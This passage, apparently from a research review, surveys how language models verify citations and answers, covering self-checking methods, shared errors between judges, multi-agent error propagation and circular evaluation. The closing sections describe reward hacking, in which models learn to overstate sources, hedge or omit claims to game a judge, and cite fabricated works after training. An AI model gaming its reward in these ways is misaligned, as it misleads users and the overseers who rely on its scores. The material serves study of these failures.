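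The shift did some good in this test, because most of the false alarms were plain mistakes. On citations, it could help or harm depending on the mix of good and bad ones. For one of the Qwen models, false alarms fell by 3.5 points and detection of real errors fell by 1.6. If a citation checker shifted by the same amounts, the effect on 100 citations would be:

| Good citations among the 100 | Fewer good citations rejected | More bad citations accepted |
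|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Context can make a judge stricter as well as more lenient. One of two Gemma models raised slightly more false alarms after an earlier repair, though Mazaheri and Mazaheri left it out of their main analysis because its verdicts hardly responded to instructions about strictness. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), judges that saw a record of the steps behind a piece of work still caught at least 99% of errors, but their rejection rate for correct work rose by 21 percentage points. The verdict on a citation can therefore depend on what else is in the conversation, which is one reason to check each citation in a fresh session.

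### Checking facts from memory

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) developed chain-of-verification to make self-checking easier. Without consulting any source, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then revises the draft.

The method worked well on lists. Asked for politicians born in New York, a model may include Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where Clinton was born, the same model may answer Chicago and then remove the name. On questions of this kind, Llama 65B's results were:

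| Method | Share of names that were right | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Questions written and answered in one prompt, with the draft visible | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Questions answered in a separate prompt, without the draft | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Hiding the draft from the model helped, because a model that can see its earlier claim tends to repeat it. But much of the improvement came from deleting names, which removed about a third of the correct names as well as wrong ones. Kamoi and colleagues regard lists as an exception, because each item is a separate fact, and checking it is much easier than writing the list.

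Separate questions could also help a citation checker, but only if it answers them from the cited page. If it answers from memory, it would be checking whether the claim is true instead of whether the page supports it, and it could confirm a false claim. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this risk, especially in technical fields where a model's knowledge may be incomplete or out of date.

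### Searching for evidence after writing

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that checks a finished text against outside evidence. The system writes questions about the text's claims, searches the web, and compares the results with the text. It edits the text to match the evidence only where the two disagree. Google's PaLM model, prompted with a few examples, wrote the questions, compared the text with the evidence, and edited it.

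People then judged the results by the AIS standard. The first two columns of figures show the average share of sentences with full support, and the last shows how often the edited text kept its original meaning:

| Text | Supported before | Supported after | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| PaLM's reasoning on yes-or-no questions | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
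| LaMDA's replies in conversations | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

Support rose in all three cases, but more than half of the sentences were still unsupported. The gain was largest where PaLM checked another model's text. This is weak evidence about self-preference, because the conversations also started with much less support and were a different kind of text.

An older editing system raised support for PaLM's factual answers further, to 48.3%, but kept the original meaning only 16% of the time. It often cut a passage to one sentence. A correction system can therefore improve its citation score by removing information.

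RARR's separate step for detecting disagreement seems to have been useful. Without it, the editor revised the text for every piece of evidence, whether or not the two disagreed. In a text about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef, it changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water", although the evidence said only that ships' ballast water is a major route for non-native species in general. On factual questions, removing the detection step lowered the final support score, measured by an entailment classifier, from 54.9 to 50.6. On yes-or-no questions, removing it raised the score slightly, from 45.1 to 46.9, but the editor also rewrote more.

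Detection still sometimes failed. One text correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC. The search found a page with an invitation to watch it on MeTV, which shows reruns, and the system replaced NBC with MeTV. The new sentence is false, and the page doesn't really support it.

A model that uses its own claim as a search query can also repeat its first judgement, because it may find a page that supports the claim even if the claim is outdated. Gao, Dai and colleagues searched for a sentence stating that California produces the most peaches in the United States and found an article that agreed. When they used the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

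Kamoi and colleagues point out that RARR searches the web only after the first draft exists. The model could have used the same evidence from the start, so RARR's gains show that evidence helps, but not that reviewing a draft does. Many current systems search before they write. They have less to gain than RARR did from checking a claim against the passages they used to write it.

### Support labels and deletion tests

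Self-RAG labels how well its statements are supported as it writes them. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues groups it with methods that use a trained verifier to choose among possible continuations, so a label of poor support can keep a sentence out of the answer. Developers train the model for this task, so its labels should be better than those of a model that is only prompted to do it.

The model writes the label right after the statement, with the same passages in its context. If it misread a passage when writing the statement, it is likely to misread it again when choosing the label. The results for chain-of-verification are consistent with this, since answers written with the draft in context were less useful than answers written without it.

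SelfCite removes the cited text and measures whether the model becomes less likely to write the claim, instead of asking the model for its opinion. In an invented example, a model gives a sentence a probability of 2% when all its sources are present. Without the cited passage, the probability falls to 0.05%. The sentence is now 40 times less likely, so the model probably relied on that passage. If the probability fell only to 1.9%, the model could have written the sentence from memory or from another source.

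This can expose post-rationalized citations, including those attached to remembered claims like the ones Abbas and colleagues studied.

But a deletion test measures whether the model relied on a page, not whether the page supports the sentence. If the model overstates what a page says, removing the page will still make the sentence much less likely, so the citation will pass. The test can also fail a good citation when a second source contains the same fact, because the model could still use that source. A deletion test and a support judge therefore catch different errors, even when the same model does both.

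### When a second look adds information

Checking its own citation gives a model new information if the check includes text the model didn't use when writing. The model may have cited a page after reading only a search snippet, or written the claim from memory and attached the page later. In either case, opening the page and comparing it with the claim is the first real check of the citation. Searching with a neutral question can also add information.

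When the model has already read the passage, a second check can catch slips, such as a wrong date or a citation attached to the wrong sentence. It is much less likely to catch a misreading, because the model still interprets the words the same way. Asking "are you sure?" adds no evidence in either case and may only change how likely the model is to report an error.

Repeated checks are useful to the extent that the model's mistakes vary from one check to the next. Suppose an answer has 20 bad citations and the model misses half of them in each check. If its misses are random, about 2 or 3 bad citations will go undetected after three checks. If it misreads the same 10 sources each time, all 10 will go undetected, and three matching verdicts will make them look more reliable than one did. When mistakes are random, repeated checks also flag more good citations by mistake. If the model wrongly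 flags 5% of the answer's 80 good citations in each check, three checks will flag about 11 of them instead of 4.

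## Why a model tends to miss its own errors

A model can check its own answer in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation or a label naming the author. But it still has the same gaps in its knowledge, so an error that looked right when it wrote the answer may look right again. This is the own-error effect, in which a judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it produced that answer itself. The most careful measurement of the effect used medical images, and most of the related evidence comes from quiz questions. Citations differ from both in ways that probably make the effect smaller for simple claims.

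### Six models judging answers about medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small vision-language models (roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters), which read images as well as text. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets, then judged its own answers in a fresh session that included the image, the question and the answer but no reference.

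On average, the judges accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and the paper's figures imply that they also accepted about 81% of the right ones. A difference of only about 10 points means they were poor judges in general, so the 71.0% alone isn't evidence that models are especially likely to miss their own errors.

To find out whether authorship mattered, Jin and colleagues gave every judge the wrong answers of all six models, 20,394 in total, without saying who had written them. They then fitted this equation to the 122,364 verdicts:

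log odds of acceptance = judge + generator + dataset + own-error term + question effects.

The judge term measures how lenient each judge is with everyone's errors, and the generator term measures how convincing each model's errors are to all judges. The own-error term measures the remaining effect when the judge and generator are the same model. Jin and colleagues report it as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no effect, and it was above 1 for all six judges.

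Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a judge accepts 50% of other models' errors, its odds are 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises them to 2.32 for its own errors, which is a chance of 2.32 / 3.32, or 70%. The last two columns convert each ratio in this way:

| Judge | Odds ratio | Own errors accepted if it accepts 50% of others' | Own errors accepted if it accepts 10% of others' |
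|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% | 20% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% | 26% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% | 33% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% | 37% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% | 49% |

These conversions apply to a single question. On many questions a judge accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing, whoever wrote the answer, so the average gap across questions is smaller. In a second test with 1,200 answers, judges accepted their own wrong answers 6 to 36 points more often than other models' wrong answers, averaging about 18 points. MedGemma had the highest odds ratio, but its gap was only 13 points.

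Ordinary confusion can't explain the effect, because the comparison is with other models' wrong answers, as in the control that Roytburg and colleagues used.

### Liking an answer and believing it

A model judging its own answer might accept an error because it favors its own style, or because it lacks the knowledge that would expose the error. Rewording the answer can remove that style, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

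Jin and colleagues used their second test, in which half of the answers were right, to look for a preference unrelated to errors. Judges favoured their own right answers by about 10 points. The preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the researchers conclude that a general preference for one's own output can't be the whole explanation.

This evidence is fairly thin. Most of the 7 points come from Gemma-4, and the average for the other five judges is about 3. Judges accept most right answers whichever model wrote them, which limits how large a measured preference can be. A judge may also favour its own right answers for reasons other than their source. Some of the other models' right answers are to questions the judge would have got wrong, so it may reject them because they conflict with the answer it would have given.

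A simpler experiment gives better evidence for missing knowledge. Jin and colleagues had models answer questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, the model got 8.3% right on the second attempt, made the same error in 75.7%, and made a different error or gave an unclear answer in the rest. Repetition is likely on yes-or-no questions because they have only one wrong answer, but models corrected even fewer of their errors on open questions (7.3%). A preference for its own wording can't explain these repeated errors, because the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

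Text models seem to check answers in a way that can make them miss their own errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that models asked to check a solution tend to work out their own and compare the two. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections they examined. A judge that checks this way also accepts a wrong solution when it repeats the mistake in it, and the model that made a mistake is the one most likely to repeat it.

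On this account, a judge should also accept other models' errors when they look plausible to it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports such a pattern. A model shown wrong answers that it had not written changed 99% of those unrelated to the question and 93% of the easy ones, but only 75% of the hard ones. A model's own errors are probably among the most plausible to it, since it produced them instead of the alternatives.

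If the problem is a stable false belief, a model that agrees with itself more often may not be safer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured self-agreement in ten leading models. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered its own question. The models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more physician-confirmed medical errors. This is a correlation across only ten models and may have other causes.

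Besides lacking knowledge, models also fail to use evidence they have. Jin and colleagues asked five models whether a marked structure lay in a given half of an image. The models answered correctly in 48% of attempts with no help, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

### Testing one detail with MirageCheck

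Jin and colleagues designed a repair, MirageCheck, that makes the same model test one specific detail instead of judging the whole answer again. It applies only to answers that the judge has already accepted. Suppose the model has said that a mass is in the left lung:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says the right lung. Without the image, it then writes a neutral question that separates the two answers, such as "On which side is the mass?"
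2. **Measure.** In a fresh session, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** In another session, it sees that record and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the record supports. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original.

Hiding the answers matters because these models tend to agree with whatever they see. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and asked it to judge the rival answers. It accepted the rival too in 73% of cases, and in 93% of cases where the two answers were "yes" and "no".

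The table gives averages over the six models and five datasets. The false rejection rates follow from the paper's other figures. In the middle row, the model describes the relevant evidence before it sees the answer:

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-check | 71% | 19% |
| Best earlier method | 59% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 36% |

MirageCheck lowers false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best earlier method, though the paper's results by dataset give 19.4 points and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The method also rejects many more right answers and needs about nine model calls per answer. But it does more than apply a stricter cutoff. On one dataset, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 64%, while rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random lowered it to 55%.

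A model's failure to catch its own errors can also compound when it revises its work. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which the model judged its answer and then used the verdict to write a new one. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Part of that fall may have come from prompting the model for a "corrected answer" even when it had accepted the previous one. Using MirageCheck as the judge prevented the fall but barely improved accuracy, which finished at 41.3%.

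A similar method might work for citations. Suppose a claim states that a drug reduced deaths, but the cited page reports only that the drug was associated with fewer deaths. A fresh session that hasn't seen the claim could use the page to answer a neutral question, such as whether the study assigned patients to the drug at random. Jin and colleagues tested only images, so applying the method to citations remains an idea.

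### Errors that different models share

A second model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors, using over 350 models and two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On the other, which usually offered ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

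Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because models that can't answer a question correctly will tend to pick the same plausible wrong option. Agreement between models from the same developer was only 2 points higher on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after adjusting for accuracy and other factors. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

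A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own will accept any wrong answer that matches its own. Suppose a generator gets 100 questions wrong and the judge gets 50 of those wrong too. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 50, the judge will accept 30 of the generator's 100 errors. Kim and colleagues found that judges used in this way overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

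Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

shared acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' false acceptance rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

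In tests of 15 open models on five datasets, errors were less correlated in pairs of models from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only a little lower, at 8.9% for pairs from different families and 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second method of reading the models' judgments, the correlation was again lower for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%).

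Under this formula, lowering the correlation between two judges' errors can achieve little. Suppose two related judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim in 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of cases. Replacing one with an equally accurate judge from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would lower this to 8.2%. If the new judge accepts 25% of false claims rather than 20%, the figure is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost.

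These family comparisons used classifiers that Gorbett and colleagues trained on each model's internal activity, so the results may not hold exactly for written verdicts. Models also shared many errors in their written verdicts. On three datasets where half of the claims were false, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, seem to find a larger benefit from mixing families. They tested 37 models on nine sets of text questions and measured how much a judge improves the answers that get through:

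gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers a judge accepts are correct, the gain from judging is 15 points. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged those of another model in its family, and largest when it judged those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at answering questions were also more likely to accept their own or their family's errors, but slightly less likely to accept other families' errors.

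The two studies are compatible. Gorbett and colleagues used claims that no model had written, so no judge was checking its own errors. Lu and colleagues had models judge answers written by themselves or by other models. Their result also arises partly because some newer models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer errors for another check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers but only 1% to 2% of those from older Llama and Qwen models.

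Errors by strong models are also harder for judges in general to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. That gap may be partly because the judge and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family, but nearly all the judges tested showed the same trend. Weaker models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to spot, while stronger ones reason consistently from an early mistake.

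### From images and quizzes to citations

The medical results probably overstate the problem for text, because the models were small and the scans were hard to read. When Jin and colleagues tested five models on samples of ordinary images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower than on medical images. The quizzes also differ from citation checking, because a model answering a quiz question has to rely on what it knows, while a citation judge is given the source.

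Models can still share errors when they have the text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on textual entailment, a task close to deciding whether a source supports a claim. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on almost none. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time.

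Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) found nearly the same figure on an e-commerce labelling task, where 21 judge set-ups were worth about 2.6 votes.

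Citation judges may share fewer errors than the judges in Kohli's study. Kohli's sentence pairs come from a collection made to study human disagreement, so many have no clear answer. The judges also chose "contradiction" too often. If the right label was "neutral", that mistake wouldn't matter for a citation, because the source fails to support the claim in either case.

The own-error effect therefore likely exists for citations, but none of these studies measured its size. Like self-preference, it should occur mostly in claims that require inference. Jin and colleagues' design would suit citations well. Several models would each judge the same set of unsupported citations, which would include some from every model. Humans would label the citations, and the judges would not be told which model wrote each one.

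### Why repeated checks help less than expected

Some systems run the same check several times and keep a citation only if it passes every time. Suppose that 90% of bad citations contain slips, which the judge passes with a probability of 0.2 on each check. The other 10% contain misreadings that the judge repeats, so they always pass. The share of bad citations that pass k checks is

0.9 × 0.2^k + 0.1.

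One check lets through 0.18 + 0.1, or 28%, of the errors, and three checks let through 0.0072 + 0.1, or 10.7%. A developer who knew only the 28% average and treated the checks as independent would predict 0.28³, or 2.2%, which is too low by a factor of about five.

The prediction fails because each check changes the mix of citations that remain. Of 100 bad citations, 28 survive the first check, and 10 of those are misreadings. Fewer than 11 survive three checks, and nearly all of them are misreadings, which further checks can't remove. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) proves the general result. If a is the chance that a bad citation passes one check, the share passing k checks is the average of a^k. This is larger than the kth power of the average a whenever a differs between citations and k is greater than 1.

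The last column of this table also takes account of the good citations that repeated checks reject by mistake. It assumes that the system starts with 80 good and 20 bad citations, and that each check independently rejects 10% of the good ones:

| Checks | Bad citations that pass | Prediction if checks were independent | Bad share of the citations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 28.0% | 7.2% |
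| 2 | 13.6% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.0003% | 6.7% |

After three checks, the remaining citations get worse as a group, because the misreadings all survive while further checks keep removing good citations. Han shows that this can happen even when the average good answer is much more likely to pass than the average bad one.

A developer can detect the problem by running the check twice on the generator's own bad citations. In this example, 13.6% would pass both times, well above the 7.8% expected if the checks were independent. The developer can't tell from two checks how many citations would always pass, because a citation that passes 90% of the time looks much the same as one that always does. Han's numerical examples are simulations, so they don't show how common such citations are in practice.

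Jin and colleagues found that, on two of their datasets, a majority vote over nine plain checks still accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56% with about as many model calls. The comparison puts voting at a disadvantage because they had turned off the randomness in the models' output, which makes the nine checks nearly identical. Only 1,103 of the 2,400 cases had a usable verdict from every method they compared.

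### One error's path through a research system

Deep research systems divide work among several models with separate roles, called agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Each agent can pass on errors that it had no way to detect.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through three open-source systems on 20 questions. For each faulty sentence in a report, they checked whether the sentence and its citations matched what the orchestrator had received. If they did, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the information, and kept working backward until they found the agent that had introduced the error.

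One error in Nvidia's AI-Q system concerned the US Space Force's plans for monitoring the space between the Earth and the Moon. The searcher's summary included a commitment to put tracking data into joint databases, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim in its notes and attached the addresses of two of the pages. The orchestrator then wrote that there were plans to do this and cited three real articles, none of which contained the claim.

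The researcher and the orchestrator both passed their local tests because each had accurately reported what it received. A judge that compared the report with the researcher's notes would approve the sentence too. The error can go unnoticed without a shared false belief, since even an unrelated judge would miss it if shown only the notes. A judge would have to read the articles to catch it.

An error can also become harder to spot when it is summarized. In another case, a researcher invented a procedure for resizing a Google computing cluster on a schedule, including command options that weren't in the cited documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague remark about scheduled limits and kept the citation. A reader could have looked up the invented options in the documentation, but the vague remark contains little to check.

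Inherited errors like these were common in only one of the three systems:

| System | Claims that their citations support | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that began earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 15.2% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 0% |

The last column probably understates how many errors agents inherit. The tracing works backward from the end and stops at the first agent that failed, so if the orchestrator drops a citation from a claim that was already false, the error is counted as the orchestrator's. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71% of the sentences that Hirsch and colleagues sampled, compared with 31% for its orchestrator. Many of the errors were missing or incomplete citations. Invented facts made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports.

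The tracing has its own self-checking problem, because GPT-5 mini judged every step and also wrote MS-Agent's research notes and draft reports. If it misses its own misreadings, the study undercounted the errors MS-Agent's agents made. Hirsch and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's judgments with people's on 50 sentences and found 76% agreement (kappa 0.62), but all 50 came from AI-Q, which doesn't use GPT-5 mini.

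One of their fixes removed a step by giving the orchestrator in AI-Q raw excerpts from the pages the researcher's notes cited, instead of the notes themselves. On 50 questions, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors for the share of supported claims were about 4 points, so the gain in precision is clearer.

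## What happens when the judge's verdict becomes the target

The error rates in earlier sections describe judges grading text that nobody had chosen for its score. Developers also use judges to choose text, either by deleting the citations a judge rejects or by training a generator on its verdicts. This changes the text the judge grades, because the bad citations it wrongly passes remain. If developers then measure success with the same judge, the evaluation is circular.

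Suppose a generator writes 80 good citations and 20 bad ones, and a judge rejects 10% of the good ones and passes 30% of the bad ones. Deleting everything the judge rejects leaves 72 good citations and 6 bad ones, which raises the actual share of good citations from 80% to 92%. But if the judge grades the remaining citations again and repeats its verdicts, it gives a score of 100%. Any other system that uses the same filter will also score 100%, however many bad citations remain.

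### Scoring systems with their own filter

Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated this situation in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, using search results from TREC 2024. They studied relevance, meaning whether a retrieved passage helps to answer a question, not whether a source supports a claim. A tool called UMBRELA had graded the passages with a language model. Clarke and Dietz re-ranked every system's results by those grades, then scored the new rankings with the same grades and with human ones.

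The score was NDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant passages come first in the best possible order. Twelve re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. The two sets of grades also disagreed more often about which of two systems was better:

| Systems compared | Pairs ordered differently before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 8% | 18% |
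| Top 20 | 24% | 28% |

The scores above 0.95 are almost automatic, because sorting passages by a set of grades produces a nearly perfect ranking according to those grades. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, compare this to treating the top ten results of BM25, a standard keyword search formula, as the relevant ones, which would give BM25 a perfect score.

The rise from 8% to 18% is harder to interpret because re-ranking with the same grades makes systems more alike, and people had graded results for only 27 queries. Some close pairs may therefore have changed order by chance. Re-ranking with UMBRELA also raised the scores people gave the systems, but it made UMBRELA a worse measure of those systems.

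Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested a similar shortcut on citations. They used AutoARGUE to score cited reports written by their system, Crucible. AutoARGUE uses a language model to check whether a report's citations support their sentences and how many key facts the report covers from a list that human assessors wrote in advance. On 19 report requests, deleting citations that failed AutoARGUE's support check raised Crucible's citation score by 18% to 20%. Also checking that the extracted passages covered the intended facts raised the gain to between 24% and 33%. When Crucible also had the assessors' list of facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

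Those are gains in the tool's score. For human grades, the nearest evidence comes from the same team's contest entries, which Dietz, Li and colleagues, in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, describe. They entered versions of Crucible in four TREC contests, two of which allow a comparison. AutoARGUE graded the citations in the first of these, and NIST assessors graded them in the second. All three versions in this table had filtered their citations with AutoARGUE's check:

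| Version of Crucible | AutoARGUE's score | Assessors' score |
|---|---|---|
| Saw expected answers, filtered citations only | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Saw expected answers, also filtered for key facts | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Saw only the questions, filtered for both | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The assessors found large differences between versions that AutoARGUE scored almost identically. Circular evaluation should produce this pattern, because the filter has already removed nearly everything AutoARGUE would mark down. But the two contests used different topics and documents, so the size of the gap is uncertain. NIST assessors also scored most submissions to the second contest about 13 points lower than a model judge did, so circularity isn't needed to explain a gap of that size.

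The filter may still have improved the citations. AutoARGUE gave an unfiltered version 0.78, and two of the three filtered versions beat the contest's median human score of 0.62. Assessors didn't grade the unfiltered version, so the size of any real improvement is unknown.

### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection repeatedly. Developers have used citation verdicts as rewards since at least 2022, when Menick and colleagues trained a model on the verdicts of a separate support judge, according to Leung and colleagues. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used the entailment classifier TRUE as the judge. A sentence gained 0.2 if its cited passages supported it and lost 0.2 if they didn't. Each citation gained or lost the same amount depending on whether it contributed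 to that support, and a separate reward covered correct answers. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward for search agents based on facts that the cited web pages support and that connect to the final answer.

An invented example shows how the judge's errors affect training. Suppose a claim earns +1 if the judge passes it and −1 if the judge fails it, and leaving the claim out earns 0. The last two columns show how many of 100 claims are of each kind:

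| Kind of claim | Chance of passing | Average reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, restates the page | 95% | +0.9 | 50 | 60 |
| Supported, but needs inference | 40% | −0.2 | 20 | 5 |
| Unsupported, overstates the page | 80% | +0.6 | 10 | 33 |
| Unsupported, cites the wrong page | 10% | −0.8 | 20 | 2 |

False acceptance teaches the model to overstate:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, and some of them turn "associated with fewer deaths" into "reduced deaths".
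2. The judge passes most of these claims, so those answers tend to earn more than answers with a wrong page or a difficult inference.
3. Training makes the wording of high-earning answers more likely, so the next batch contains more overstatement.

False rejection teaches the model to leave out good claims. A supported claim that needs inference loses 0.2 on average, so the model scores higher by omitting it. The model can also hedge, for example by writing that a drug "may" reduce deaths, if the judge passes the weaker wording more often. Even when the average reward stays positive, the incentive to cite can be small. A judge that rejects 47% of good citations, like the strictest of the eight that Leung and colleagues tested, would give each good citation an average reward of only 0.06. They expect models to hedge and cite less under a strict judge and to exploit a lenient one, but they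 didn't train a model to check.

In the example, the pass rate rises from 66% to 86% while the share of supported claims falls from 70% to 65%. The judge's false acceptance rate rises from 33% to 76%, although its chance of passing each kind of claim hasn't changed. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far below the rate after training.

Using the judge's verdict as a target is particularly risky when the judge is related to the generator. If both models treat "associated with" as "reduced", overstated claims are likely to pass from the start. Preference leakage could make this worse if the judge also produced some of the generator's training data.

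### Why noise matters less than bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Random noise in the judge's scores largely averages out over thousands of answers. Bias depends on features of the answer, such as its length or confident tone, so a model can learn to produce those features. In this account, reward hacking means that training increasingly raises the bias in the score instead of the answer's true quality.

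*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a bias that is the same for every answer cannot make a judge's scores rise while true quality falls, because it shifts them all by a constant. The paper therefore looks for hacking by grading the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. The warning sign is a rising score from the training judge and a falling score from the stronger one. For a citation reward, a judge's overall strictness thus matters less than whether it is more lenient towards some kinds of bad citation than others.

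### What happened in training experiments

Training a model with a reward that ignores citations seems not to change how it cites. Khan and Bhuyan compared a Qwen model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it. The agents were rewarded for correct answers and not penalised for citing the wrong passage. The training made no detectable difference to how often planted words moved a citation to the wrong text.

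Directly rewarding citations raised citation scores in a study by Huang, Hu and colleagues. The share of citations that helped to support their sentences rose from 46% to 60% on a set of questions needing long answers. But TRUE supplied both the reward and the test score, so the evaluation was circular. On questions from ExpertQA, which the researchers hadn't used in training, the share of supported sentences rose from 51% to 66% by a similar automatic measure. The share of claims that were factually correct stayed at about 84%, so only the measure closest to the reward improved on ExpertQA.

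People would need to grade citations from before and after training to show how much of the gain was real. Huang, Hu and colleagues inspected 30 responses, all from after training. Judging by their percentages, they found 19 citation errors, of which 12 were misreadings of the cited passages and only one came from mixing up passage numbers. They also noticed that the trained model stayed closer to the wording of its sources, as we would expect from the example above if a model is rewarded most for restating the page.

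When the model was rewarded for citations alone, it gave fewer correct answers. On questions that ask for a list, the share of correct items it found fell from 17.5% to 12.6%. A citation reward doesn't measure whether a claim answers the question.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reduces the circularity by training its reward model on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and grading the results with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The reward model agreed well with people on 100 samples (kappa 0.82). That supports the choice of reward, but it doesn't show what people would have thought of the answers before and after training. The two Claude models, being from the same family, may also share some of the biases that using separate models is meant to remove.

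Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked ordinary open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, before and after training, and checked whether the works they cited existed. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the works were real. It preferred the trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

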